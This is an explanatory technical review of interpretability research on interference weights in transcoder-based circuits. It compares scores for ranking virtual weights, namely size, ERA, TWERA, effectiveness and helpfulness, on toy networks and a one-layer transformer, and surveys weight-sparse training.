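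The network now has separate matrices for writing into and reading out of the narrow layer, and its virtual weights are $U = W_{\text{up}} W_{\text{down}}$. Real and interference weights overlap in size, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no size cutoff separates them. Olah and colleagues had to search for settings that produced the overlap, and found none in which all the features they wanted to reproduce remained after training to convergence.

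### Two definitions of interference

Olah and colleagues define interference weights in two ways:

- By difference: a virtual weight is the sum of an ideal weight, which the connection would have if features did not have to share dimensions, and an interference weight.
- By loss: a weight is interference if removing it does not make the network's loss worse. The change in loss is $\Delta L = L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}}$, so a real weight has a positive $\Delta L$.

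The two can disagree. Suppose an output should always be 0, but source P has a weight of +0.3 to it and source Q a weight of −0.3. Each source fires at 1 on 30% of inputs, independently of the other. The output is wrong when P fires without Q, which happens on 21% of inputs. The average squared error is then:

| Weight removed | Error | $\Delta L$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0189 | |
| P's | 0 | −0.0189 |
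| Q's | 0.0270 | +0.0081 |
| Both | 0 | −0.0189 |

The ideal weights for P and Q are both zero, so both weights are pure interference under the first definition, which measures the difference from the ideal weight. Under the second, which is based on whether removing a weight raises the loss, Q's weight is real because it cancels part of the damage that P's weight does. The definitions also give different results for a connection whose weight should be 1 but is only 0.7. The first assigns it −0.3 of interference, while the second would probably count it as real, because removing the whole weight would probably raise the loss.

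*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* adopts the loss definition, which sorts individual weights instead of splitting each one into two parts.

Both definitions are impractical for a large model. Finding the ideal weights means storing a full matrix of connections and training it on a lot of data, and the loss definition requires a separate test for every weight. Olah and colleagues point out that today's CLTs have tens of millions of features and worry that researchers will eventually need billions.

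Compressed sensing is a set of methods for recovering a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a few weighted sums of it. Using it to calculate the ideal weights from the compressed ones would require the compressed weights to be sums of the ideal ones, which Olah and colleagues doubt. For example, suppose two features must each be multiplied by 2 and are stored in a single dimension, one as positive numbers and the other as negative ones. A single weight of 2 works for both features, whereas adding the two ideal weights would give 4.

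### Four cheap scores

Olah and colleagues test four scores that take little compute: the size of the virtual weight, expected attribution, target-weighted attribution, and how often the connection has an effect. They count a weight as real if removing it raises the loss by more than 0.0001, and they include the exact change in loss, $\Delta L$, as an ideal score for comparison.

The effect of this cutoff depends on whether the loss sums or averages over the 128 outputs. In the harder circuit, a source's squared activation averages 0.1. If the network were otherwise perfect, removing a weight of size $w$ could therefore raise the squared error of one output by at most $0.1w^2$. To count as real, a weight must be at least 0.03 if the loss sums over the outputs, or at least 0.36 if it averages over them. In the second case, over a third of the true connections in $A$ would fail the cutoff.

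To evaluate a score, one keeps the weights it ranks highest and checks how many are real. Precision is the share of kept weights that are real, and recall is the share of real weights that are kept. Olah and colleagues plot precision against recall for each score, but argue that recall is the wrong measure because some real weights matter much more than others. They replace it with "loss gain", the sum of $\Delta L$ over the kept weights.

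For example, suppose three real weights have $\Delta L$ values of 0.01, 0.0005 and 0.0002. A score that finds only the largest has a recall of 33% but captures 93% of the total $\Delta L$.

Olah and colleagues call the loss-gain results "much more promising", which suggests that the real weights the low-compute scores miss are mostly unimportant. They do not say which of the four scores does best, so the note is not evidence that TWERA beats ERA, or that either beats ranking by size.

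An acknowledged weakness of loss gain is that it adds up the effects of removing each weight alone. In the example with P and Q, the separate effects add up to −0.0108, but removing both weights changes the error by −0.0189. Q's weight is useful only while P's is present.

### Removing many weights at once

In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison and added a test that removes weights jointly, because they expected weights to interact. For each score, they kept the top $k$ weights, set the rest to zero and measured the loss on test data. They repeated this for different values of $k$ to get a curve. A good score keeps the loss low even when few weights remain.

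The rebuilt version of the harder circuit makes one change, which is to freeze the matrix that writes into the narrow layer at its initial values, so that only the reading side learns. This reproduced the patterns in the original note consistently across learning rates and initialisations, but it also prevents the network from arranging its source features to reduce interference, which a language model can do.

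The test includes the four original scores, with ERA and TWERA in their standard form. The frequency score is the fraction of inputs on which source and target are both active. It doesn't include the virtual weight, so a strong connection and a negligible one get the same score if their features fire together equally often.

Arora and colleagues compare these with two kinds of method that learn from the loss. One is expected gradients, which repeatedly picks a random point on the way from a fully removed set of weights to the intact one and uses the slope of the loss there to estimate each weight's importance. The other is their own method, matryoshka attribution, which learns one score $s$ per weight:

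1. Draw a random number $k$ of weights to keep.
2. Multiply each weight by $\sigma(s + c_k)$, a number between 0 and 1 that increases with the weight's score. The constant $c_k$ is the same for all weights and makes these multipliers add up to $k$.
3. Run the network, measure the loss and adjust all the scores to reduce it.

Because $k$ changes at every step, the method learns a single ranking that must work for both small and large sets of weights. All the scores start at zero, so the first step shrinks every weight by the same factor, much as in expected gradients. After that, the multipliers differ, and each weight's score depends on which other weights are still present.

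Each method ran for 3,000 steps with one example per step. Arora and colleagues write that expected gradients and matryoshka attribution "vastly outperform" the four older scores. When they plotted precision against $\Delta L$, the learned methods came close to the ideal score. The method they call "Stepless IG", apparently expected gradients, best recovered the known weights of $A$.

Matryoshka attribution did best on joint removal when trained with the Adam optimiser. It ranked the interference weights by how harmful they were, so removing the most harmful ones brought the loss below that of the "true model", presumably the trained network with all its weights. The other methods had trouble ranking the interference weights.

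This is good evidence that the older scores could be improved a lot, but the comparison is uneven. The learned methods have access to the correct outputs, while ERA and TWERA do not, and two of the tests measure loss. In the example with P and Q, the output fires only when P is active and Q is not. P's weight therefore has an ERA of 0.063 and a TWERA of 0.3, although it causes the entire error, and Q's weight scores zero on both.

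The learned methods are also much harder to apply to large models. In the toy network, matryoshka attribution has to learn 16,384 scores. For a CLT with 10 million features, it would have to learn about 5 × 10¹³, and it would also need a version of the model that uses every virtual weight separately. ERA and TWERA avoid both requirements.

### What the toy circuits leave out

Researchers know the features of these networks in advance, but in a language model they have to learn them with a transcoder. The transcoder can get the features wrong, and then even a perfect list of real weights describes the wrong units. Shi and colleagues describe testing sparse autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions. Two types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variation in the data but had features close to only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. Another type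 recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting.

The toy networks also have a single layer and no attention, and their loss depends directly on the target's activation. In a deep model, a target may be important only because of what later layers do with it.

The most serious limitation for judging ERA and TWERA is that the harder circuit's inputs fire independently, so any source may be active with any other.

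The average activation of a source is 0.15, and it stays roughly the same when a target to which the source is only weakly linked is active. If a target's only true source has a weight of 0.5, then without interference the target fires when that source exceeds 0.2, and the source's average activation on those inputs is 0.6. TWERA's weighting raises this average to 0.73. The co-activation statistics are therefore four or five times larger for the true source than for a weakly linked one, but only because the true source drives the target. In a real transcoder, however, most pairs have a co-activation multiplier of exactly zero.

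### Features that never fire together

In an appendix, Olah and colleagues examine a copying network with two groups of 100 features each. Each input activates two random features from one group and none from the other. The weights between the groups vary more than the weights within them, and some are very large and negative.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes simultaneous interference, in which two active features distort each other, from alternating interference, in which one feature is active and the network must detect that the other is not. Toy models avoid simultaneous interference but tolerate a lot of alternating interference. Features from different groups can never interfere simultaneously. If one pushes the other's output far below zero, the ReLU sets it to 0, which is the correct output.

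Ranking by size would put these large negative weights near the top. ERA and TWERA would give them a score of zero, as long as the silent group's outputs stay silent. Of the 40,000 weights in this network, 20,000 connect different groups, so weighting by co-activation would remove half of the weights. The harder circuit cannot be used to test this because its inputs are independent.

But some of the removed weights are useful. Suppose two features of the second group are active, and one has an unwanted weight that would make an output of the first group fire. A large negative weight from the other feature to the same output can prevent this mistake. Removing the negative weight raises the loss, so it is real by the loss definition, but like other strong inhibitors it scores zero.

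Features that tend to occur together cause a different problem. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar copying network on real text. Each of its 10,000 inputs records whether a particular common word appears in a passage, and the network must reproduce these inputs through a narrow layer. Words that often appear together got similar directions, so "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas", and the names of the months form a circle.

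Interference of this kind improves the output. Prieto and colleagues show that in a network without a ReLU, if the data vary along no more directions than the layer has dimensions, interference exactly makes up the shortfall from a feature's own weight. For example, a feature with a weight of 0.6 to its own output gets the remaining 0.4 from related features. The effect was stronger in narrow layers and in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in training language models.

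The weight from "December" to "Christmas" is interference by the difference definition, since each word should only copy itself. By the loss definition it can be real, because it improves the reconstruction. ERA and TWERA would score it highly because the two words often occur together. Its score would also rise when a passage mentions only "December" and the weight makes the output for "Christmas" fire by mistake.

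## Tests against the loss of a trained one-layer transformer

Outside toy circuits, there is no known answer to check a score against, but researchers can remove a virtual weight and see whether the model's predictions get better or worse. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson did this for a trained transformer small enough that they could score every virtual weight.

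### A small model with 331 million virtual weights

The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons, and 2.9 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and it reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. Turner, Wu and Batson trained it on about 98 million tokens. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of ln 4,096, or 8.32 nats. The trained model has a loss of 3.38 nats on held-out text, so its weights together reduce the loss by 4.94 nats per token.

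Using a single layer also avoids most of the doubt about whether the units are the right ones. Input and output tokens are entries in the vocabulary, so only the MLP needs a transcoder, which has 4,096 features. The sources also include the 1,024 positions in the text, because the model adds a fixed vector for each position to the residual stream, which brings the total to 5,120 possible inputs. The targets are logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token, which the softmax function turns into probabilities.

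The virtual weights between these units fall into six families:

| Family | What a weight does | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to logits | An input raises or lowers a logit directly | 21 million |
| Features to logits | A feature raises or lowers a logit | 17 million |
| Tokens to logits through attention | The same for an input that a head copies from another token | 84 million |
| Tokens to features | An input raises or lowers a feature's input directly | 21 million |
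| Tokens to features through attention | The same for an input that a head copies | 84 million |
| Query-key (QK) weights | Two inputs raise or lower a head's attention from one to the other | 105 million |

The inputs include the positions in every row that involves tokens. The three attention families are large because each head has its own table. The virtual weights total about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters. With the transcoder's error added back, this expanded model computes exactly what the original transformer does.

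None of the six families connects two features, because the model has only one MLP and therefore no later features for earlier ones to affect. ERA and TWERA were designed for connections between features, so the experiment can test them only by analogy, on weights from tokens to features and from features to logits.

### Effectiveness

Turner, Wu and Batson score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much the weight changes the model's output, whether for better or worse. The exact quantity would be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the output probabilities with and without the weight. It measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero if they are identical. Effectiveness is its second-order approximation:

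$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(\Delta z)\big]$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the list of changes that the weight makes to the logits on one token, and the variance is over possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities $p$. Variance is the right measure because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A weight that raised every logit by 2, for example, would give a variance of zero.

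The formula becomes simple for a weight into a single logit. The weight adds $sV$ to that logit, where $s$ is the source's activation, and nothing to the others. A quantity that equals $sV$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise has a variance of $p(1-p)(sV)^2$. Since $V$ is the same on every token, it can move outside the average:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,V^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big]$$

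For a token or position, $s$ is 1 if that token or position is present and 0 otherwise. For a feature, $s$ is the activation. Like ERA, the score combines the virtual weight with a dataset statistic that doesn't involve the weight, so one pass over the data is enough to score all the weights in the family.

The factor $p(1-p)$ replaces ERA's indicator, because a logit has no threshold below which it counts as inactive. The factor is almost zero when the target token is very unlikely or almost certain, and peaks at ¼ when the token's probability is one half. The score also squares the contribution, which removes its sign and gives strong activations more influence.

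Suppose a source token makes up one in 1,000 tokens and has two virtual weights:

| | Weight X | Weight Y |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | 3 | 1 |
| Target's probability when the source is present | 0.0001 | 0.3 |
| $p(1-p)$ | 0.0001 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ |

Weight Y is a third as large as weight X but over 200 times as effective, because its target is a plausible continuation.

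For a weight into a feature, the score is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_{ij}^2\,\text{Var}_p(v_j)\big]$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the counterfactual effect on the target feature and $v_j$ is the list of that feature's weights into the logits. The variance term asks how much a change in the feature would affect the output. ERA and TWERA have no such term. Turner, Wu and Batson regard them as proxies for effectiveness, on the assumption that a large effect inside the model carries through to the output.

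### Helpfulness

The second score, helpfulness, is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. It is positive for a weight that improves the predictions and negative for one that harms them. This is the same measure used for the toy circuits.

For weights into a logit, Turner, Wu and Batson derive an exact formula. Removing the weight lowers the target's logit by $sV$. Let $y$ be 1 if the target really is the next token and 0 if it isn't. Then

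$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\!\big(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-sV})\big) + sV\,y\big]$$

The logarithm accounts for the probability that moves from the target to the other tokens, or from the other tokens to the target if the weight is negative.

The exact KL divergence for the same removal has the same form, with $p$ in place of $y$. The two scores are therefore related by

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}[\text{KL}] + V\,\mathbb{E}\big[s\,(y - p)\big]$$

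Effectiveness estimates the first term, which is never negative. The second term is the virtual weight times the model's average error about the target on tokens where the source is active. If the model predicts the target too often on those tokens, a positive weight makes the error worse.

Take weight Y, with a contribution of 1 and a target probability of 0.3. Its effectiveness per occurrence of the source is 0.105 whatever the text contains, but its helpfulness depends on how often the target actually comes next:

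| Target is the next token on | Helpfulness per occurrence of the source |
|---|---|
| 20% of occurrences | −0.010 |
| 30% of occurrences | +0.090 |
| 40% of occurrences | +0.190 |

The relation also shows why a trained model can contain harmful weights. Training adjusts 2.9 million parameters, and a change to any of them alters many virtual weights, so the average error $\mathbb{E}[s(y-p)]$ stays somewhat off zero for most of the 331 million virtual weights. If training could adjust each virtual weight separately, it would do so until this average was zero, because until then a small change in $V$ would lower the loss, and no weight could then be harmful.

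Weights that do not lead directly to a logit have no such formula. There are about 210 million of them, and measuring the effect of one on the loss takes separate runs of the model without it. A typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it takes a lot of data to tell whether it helps or hurts on average. Turner, Wu and Batson used the whole training set for the weights in their worked examples and a billion tokens for each weight in their random samples.

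### The weight from "IN" to "utions"

Some of the capitalised paper titles in the training data contain the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the correct continuation is "E". The logits are the sum of contributions from the current token and its position, from attention, and from the MLP. The first contribution is highest for " Mrs", the second for "ely" and the third for "ATION", but "E" is the only continuation for which all three are fairly high, so the model predicts it.

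The largest direct weight from "IN", however, goes to "utions". Because that pair never occurs in the training data, $y$ in the helpfulness formula is always zero, and a positive weight can only raise the loss. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Other parts of the model lower the logit for "utions" enough to keep it improbable, so the large weight has little effect on the output. To the researchers' knowledge, this is the first interference weight demonstrated in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss. It connects an input token directly to an output token, so it can't be an artifact of a badly trained transcoder.

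Correcting only for how often the source fires would not have exposed this weight, so the correction has to come from the target. All 4,096 weights from "IN" into the logits have the same source, which is either present at strength 1 or absent. Multiplying them by the source's average activation leaves their order unchanged, with "utions" still first.

Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the rest of the top weights also lead to upper-case continuations that sound plausible after "IN". Their order largely matches the order by helpfulness. The raw virtual weights from "IN" were a poor guide because they roughly follow a normal distribution with a median about a third of the largest, so even "utions" doesn't stand out much. The effectiveness values span ten orders of magnitude, and their median is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. But there is no gap between effective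 and ineffective weights, so any cutoff is a matter of choice.

Raw weights aren't always misleading. For one transcoder feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest virtual weights raise the logits of the East Asian full stop and of the bytes that begin Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, while the strongest negative weights lower the logits of tokens such as " European". These weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the list.

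Another feature responds mostly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list, but the most harmful weights are still scattered among the helpful ones at high effectiveness, because a score without a sign can't separate them.

### The newline feature

A third feature fires strongly only on newline tokens, mostly in blocks of repeated declarations in languages such as Java and TypeScript, and much more weakly on some other whitespace tokens. The raw weights from tokens and positions to this feature are confusing. The largest positive weights come from positions. The weight from the newline token is positive but small, and doesn't stand out from many others. The most negative weights come from whitespace tokens, including some similar to those on which the feature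 sometimes fires.

The feature doesn't depend strongly on a token's position in the text, although its direct weights from positions, read alone, suggest that it does. Position information also reaches the feature through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel. Turner, Wu and Batson plotted one against the other for every position in 271 texts. When the direct input rose by 1, the input through attention fell by 0.993 on average, and this relation accounted for 91% of the variation. The sum of the two inputs never exceeded about 30% of the input that the feature needs to fire.

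The most effective and most helpful weights come from the newline and the whitespace tokens. On both kinds of token, the attention heads look back at similar pieces of code, such as "public" and ");", and give the feature similar amounts of input, which indicates that the token is in the right kind of code. Whitespace tokens have negative direct weights, so they need more input from attention for the feature to fire. For example, if the feature needs an input of 4 to fire and attention provides 5, a newline with a direct weight of 0.1 brings the input to 5.1, and the feature fires. A whitespace token with a weight of −2 brings it to 3, and the feature does not fire.

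ERA and TWERA would probably capture the excitation from the newline token but mostly miss the inhibition from other whitespace tokens. The feature fires almost entirely on newlines, so the newline token's multiplier would be close to 1 under conditional ERA. Each of the 1,024 positions would have a multiplier of around a thousandth if the feature's active tokens are spread evenly over the text. The small newline weight would therefore score above the large position weights. But the other whitespace tokens are mostly present when the feature is inactive, so their inhibition would largely vanish from the scores. Those inhibitory weights distinguish a newline from other whitespace in the same block of code. Effectiveness captures them because it uses the counterfactual effect.

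### Pruning the whole model

The worked examples are a handful of units that the researchers picked. To measure how well effectiveness works overall, they removed weights from the expanded model in order, starting with the least effective, and recorded the loss on held-out text:

| Share of virtual weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
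| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Together, the weights reduce the loss by 4.94 nats. Removing 70% of them gives up about 0.2% of that reduction, and removing 85% gives up about 1.4%. Removing the smallest virtual weights first gave a higher loss at every level of pruning. This also held within each family, except for the negative weights from features to logits.

This is good evidence that most virtual weights do almost nothing, and that a score based on data identifies those weights better than size does. The remaining model is still far from sparse. With 15% of the virtual weights kept, it has 17 times as many weights as the original transformer has parameters. Keeping only 1% makes the two numbers roughly equal, but the predictions are much worse.

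The researchers then sampled 1,111 weights, oversampling the most effective ones, and measured the helpfulness of each. The least effective weights had a helpfulness near zero, as expected. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and within each family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Virtual weight size did not separate helpful from harmful weights as consistently.

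Turner, Wu and Batson explain that training puts strong pressure on the most consequential weights to be correct and little on those that hardly affect the output. The relation between the two scores suggests a more specific mechanism for weights into logits. The KL term grows roughly with the square of a weight's contribution, while the error term grows in proportion to it. The error term, which can have either sign, therefore dominates when the contribution is small, and the KL term, which is always positive, tends to outweigh it when the contribution is large.

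### How many weights are helpful

To estimate how sparse the model could become under an ideal score, Turner, Wu and Batson drew a second sample, of 7,765 weights from the whole population. Of these, 47.6% were helpful on average, 12.7% had no effect and the remaining 40% or so were harmful. Many of the average effects are too small to distinguish from zero, but weights with a clearly positive value still make up tens of percent of the sample. If all of those have to stay, the pruned model will have tens of millions of weights.

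A less strict criterion gives a smaller number. The top 2.43% of the sampled weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness of the helpful weights. Keeping the same share of all the weights would mean keeping about 8 million, nearly three times the original parameter count. Accounting for 99% takes 13.6% of the weights, or about 45 million. The 90% estimate rests on only about 190 sampled weights, and both estimates ignore interactions between weights.

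The researchers conclude that a better score would not make the model much sparser, and a rough calculation supports this. If the sample is representative, the helpful values of all 331 million weights add up to about 6 nats. An ideal ranking that kept 13.6% of the weights would lose 1% of that total, or 0.06 nats. Keeping the top 15% by effectiveness raises the loss by 0.07 nats, which is nearly as good.

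The same calculation leaves more room for improving the loss. The harmful values add up to about 0.5 nats, which is a lot for a model with a loss of 3.38. Pruning by effectiveness keeps the most damaging of these weights because effectiveness has no sign. A signed score could identify them for removal. The sum probably overstates the gain, because a harmful weight can partly cancel another harmful weight or a helpful one.

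### Effectiveness compared with expected attribution

Turner, Wu and Batson also compared effectiveness with expected attribution, which is the closest this experiment comes to testing ERA. They plotted the two scores against each other for roughly 27,000 weights, including the 300 highest by each score in every panel, and judged the scores quite similar.

The version of expected attribution in this comparison differs from ERA in two ways. For weights into features, it uses the counterfactual effect. For QK weights and weights into the output, it replaces the indicator with a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the target's input changes. The gradient of an output token's probability with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, so the expected attribution of such a weight is

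$$V\,\mathbb{E}\big[s\,p(1-p)\big]$$

When a source is either 0 or 1, $s$ equals $s^2$, so effectiveness is exactly half the virtual weight times this quantity. The two scores therefore have to be similar, but they can still rank weights differently because effectiveness includes the virtual weight a second time.

The agreement therefore provides little evidence about the original formula. The change to the counterfactual effect already corrects ERA's worst known fault, which is that it misses strong inhibitors. The comparison also omits the weighting by the target's activation that defines TWERA. No one appears to have pruned this model by ERA or TWERA in their published form and measured the loss.

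The researchers consider effectiveness an improvement because it discounts effects that never reach the output and handles inhibition better. But they caution readers not to give the switch much weight, since they tried several related scores and expect little from further refinement. They also note that effectiveness and helpfulness are hard to compute for large models, except for weights into the logits, so proxies that take less computation, such as ERA and TWERA, may still be useful there.

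They think a better basis, meaning a different choice of units, would help more, because a network can have many nonzero weights in one basis and few in another. Suppose any of 1,000 word-ending tokens can be followed by any of 2,000 word-starting tokens. Direct connections between tokens need 2 million weights to express this rule, and because all of them help, no score could justify removing any. Adding one unit in between that stands for "a new word starts here" reduces this to 3,000 weights. The transcoder could also be improved, because some of its features respond to several unrelated things, and the four attention heads probably do too.

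### What a single layer cannot test

In this model, a feature writes directly to the logits, so it matters only if it affects plausible tokens. This makes the assumption behind ERA and TWERA easier to satisfy than in a deep model. In a deep model, a large change in a feature may have no effect on the output because later layers compensate for it or do not use it, and a small change may matter a great deal if later features amplify it. The term $\text{Var}_p(v_j)$ in the effectiveness formula has no simple equivalent in a deep model, because a feature's effect on the logits would depend on every path through the later layers and on each prompt's attention patterns.

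The model also lacks the conditions that have made virtual weights hardest to read. It has no normalisation, few features by current standards, and no paths that cross several layers. Interference may well be worse between the millions of features in a large cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The smallest experiment that could test the published formulas directly would use a two-layer transformer with a transcoder in each layer. Researchers could prune the weights between the two sets of features by size, ERA, TWERA and effectiveness in turn, then compare the losses.

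### Training for sparse connections

All of these scores rank the weights of a trained model. Another approach is to train the model to have sparse connections, which leaves fewer weights to rank.

Drori (2025), in *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, trained transcoders for Pythia-70M, a six-layer open model, together with a mask that sets most virtual weights between features to zero. The mask is learned during training and keeps the same connections for every input. It can keep a connection from a strongly inhibiting feature. In a run with a median of about 100 connections per feature, many of the features and connections seemed interpretable, but Drori doubted that they gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary transcoders, and did not check this. Many features also never fired, apparently for reasons mostly unrelated to the mask.

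The mask needs an entry for every pair of features, which takes too much memory for large models. Drori suggests choosing about 1,000 candidate connections per feature from co-occurrence statistics and training the mask on those alone. ERA's co-activation counts could supply such a list, but the list would again leave out inhibitors that keep their targets inactive.

A more radical option is to make the language model's own weights sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Across 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the part of the model needed for a task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same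 pretraining loss.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked a language model to write a short rule for when removing a single weight changes the transformer's predictions, then tested the rule on new text. The rule held up for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights still lack a simple description that this method can find.

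Small circuits can also be misleading. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment and then applied the same pruning method to the nonsense task of continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 units that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned the task. Drori attributes this to the pruning method, not the sparse training.

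The larger obstacle is the compute required. Gao and colleagues say that weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still says that they need much more compute than ordinary training and are hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. For existing models, Gao and colleagues have preliminary results from training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two.
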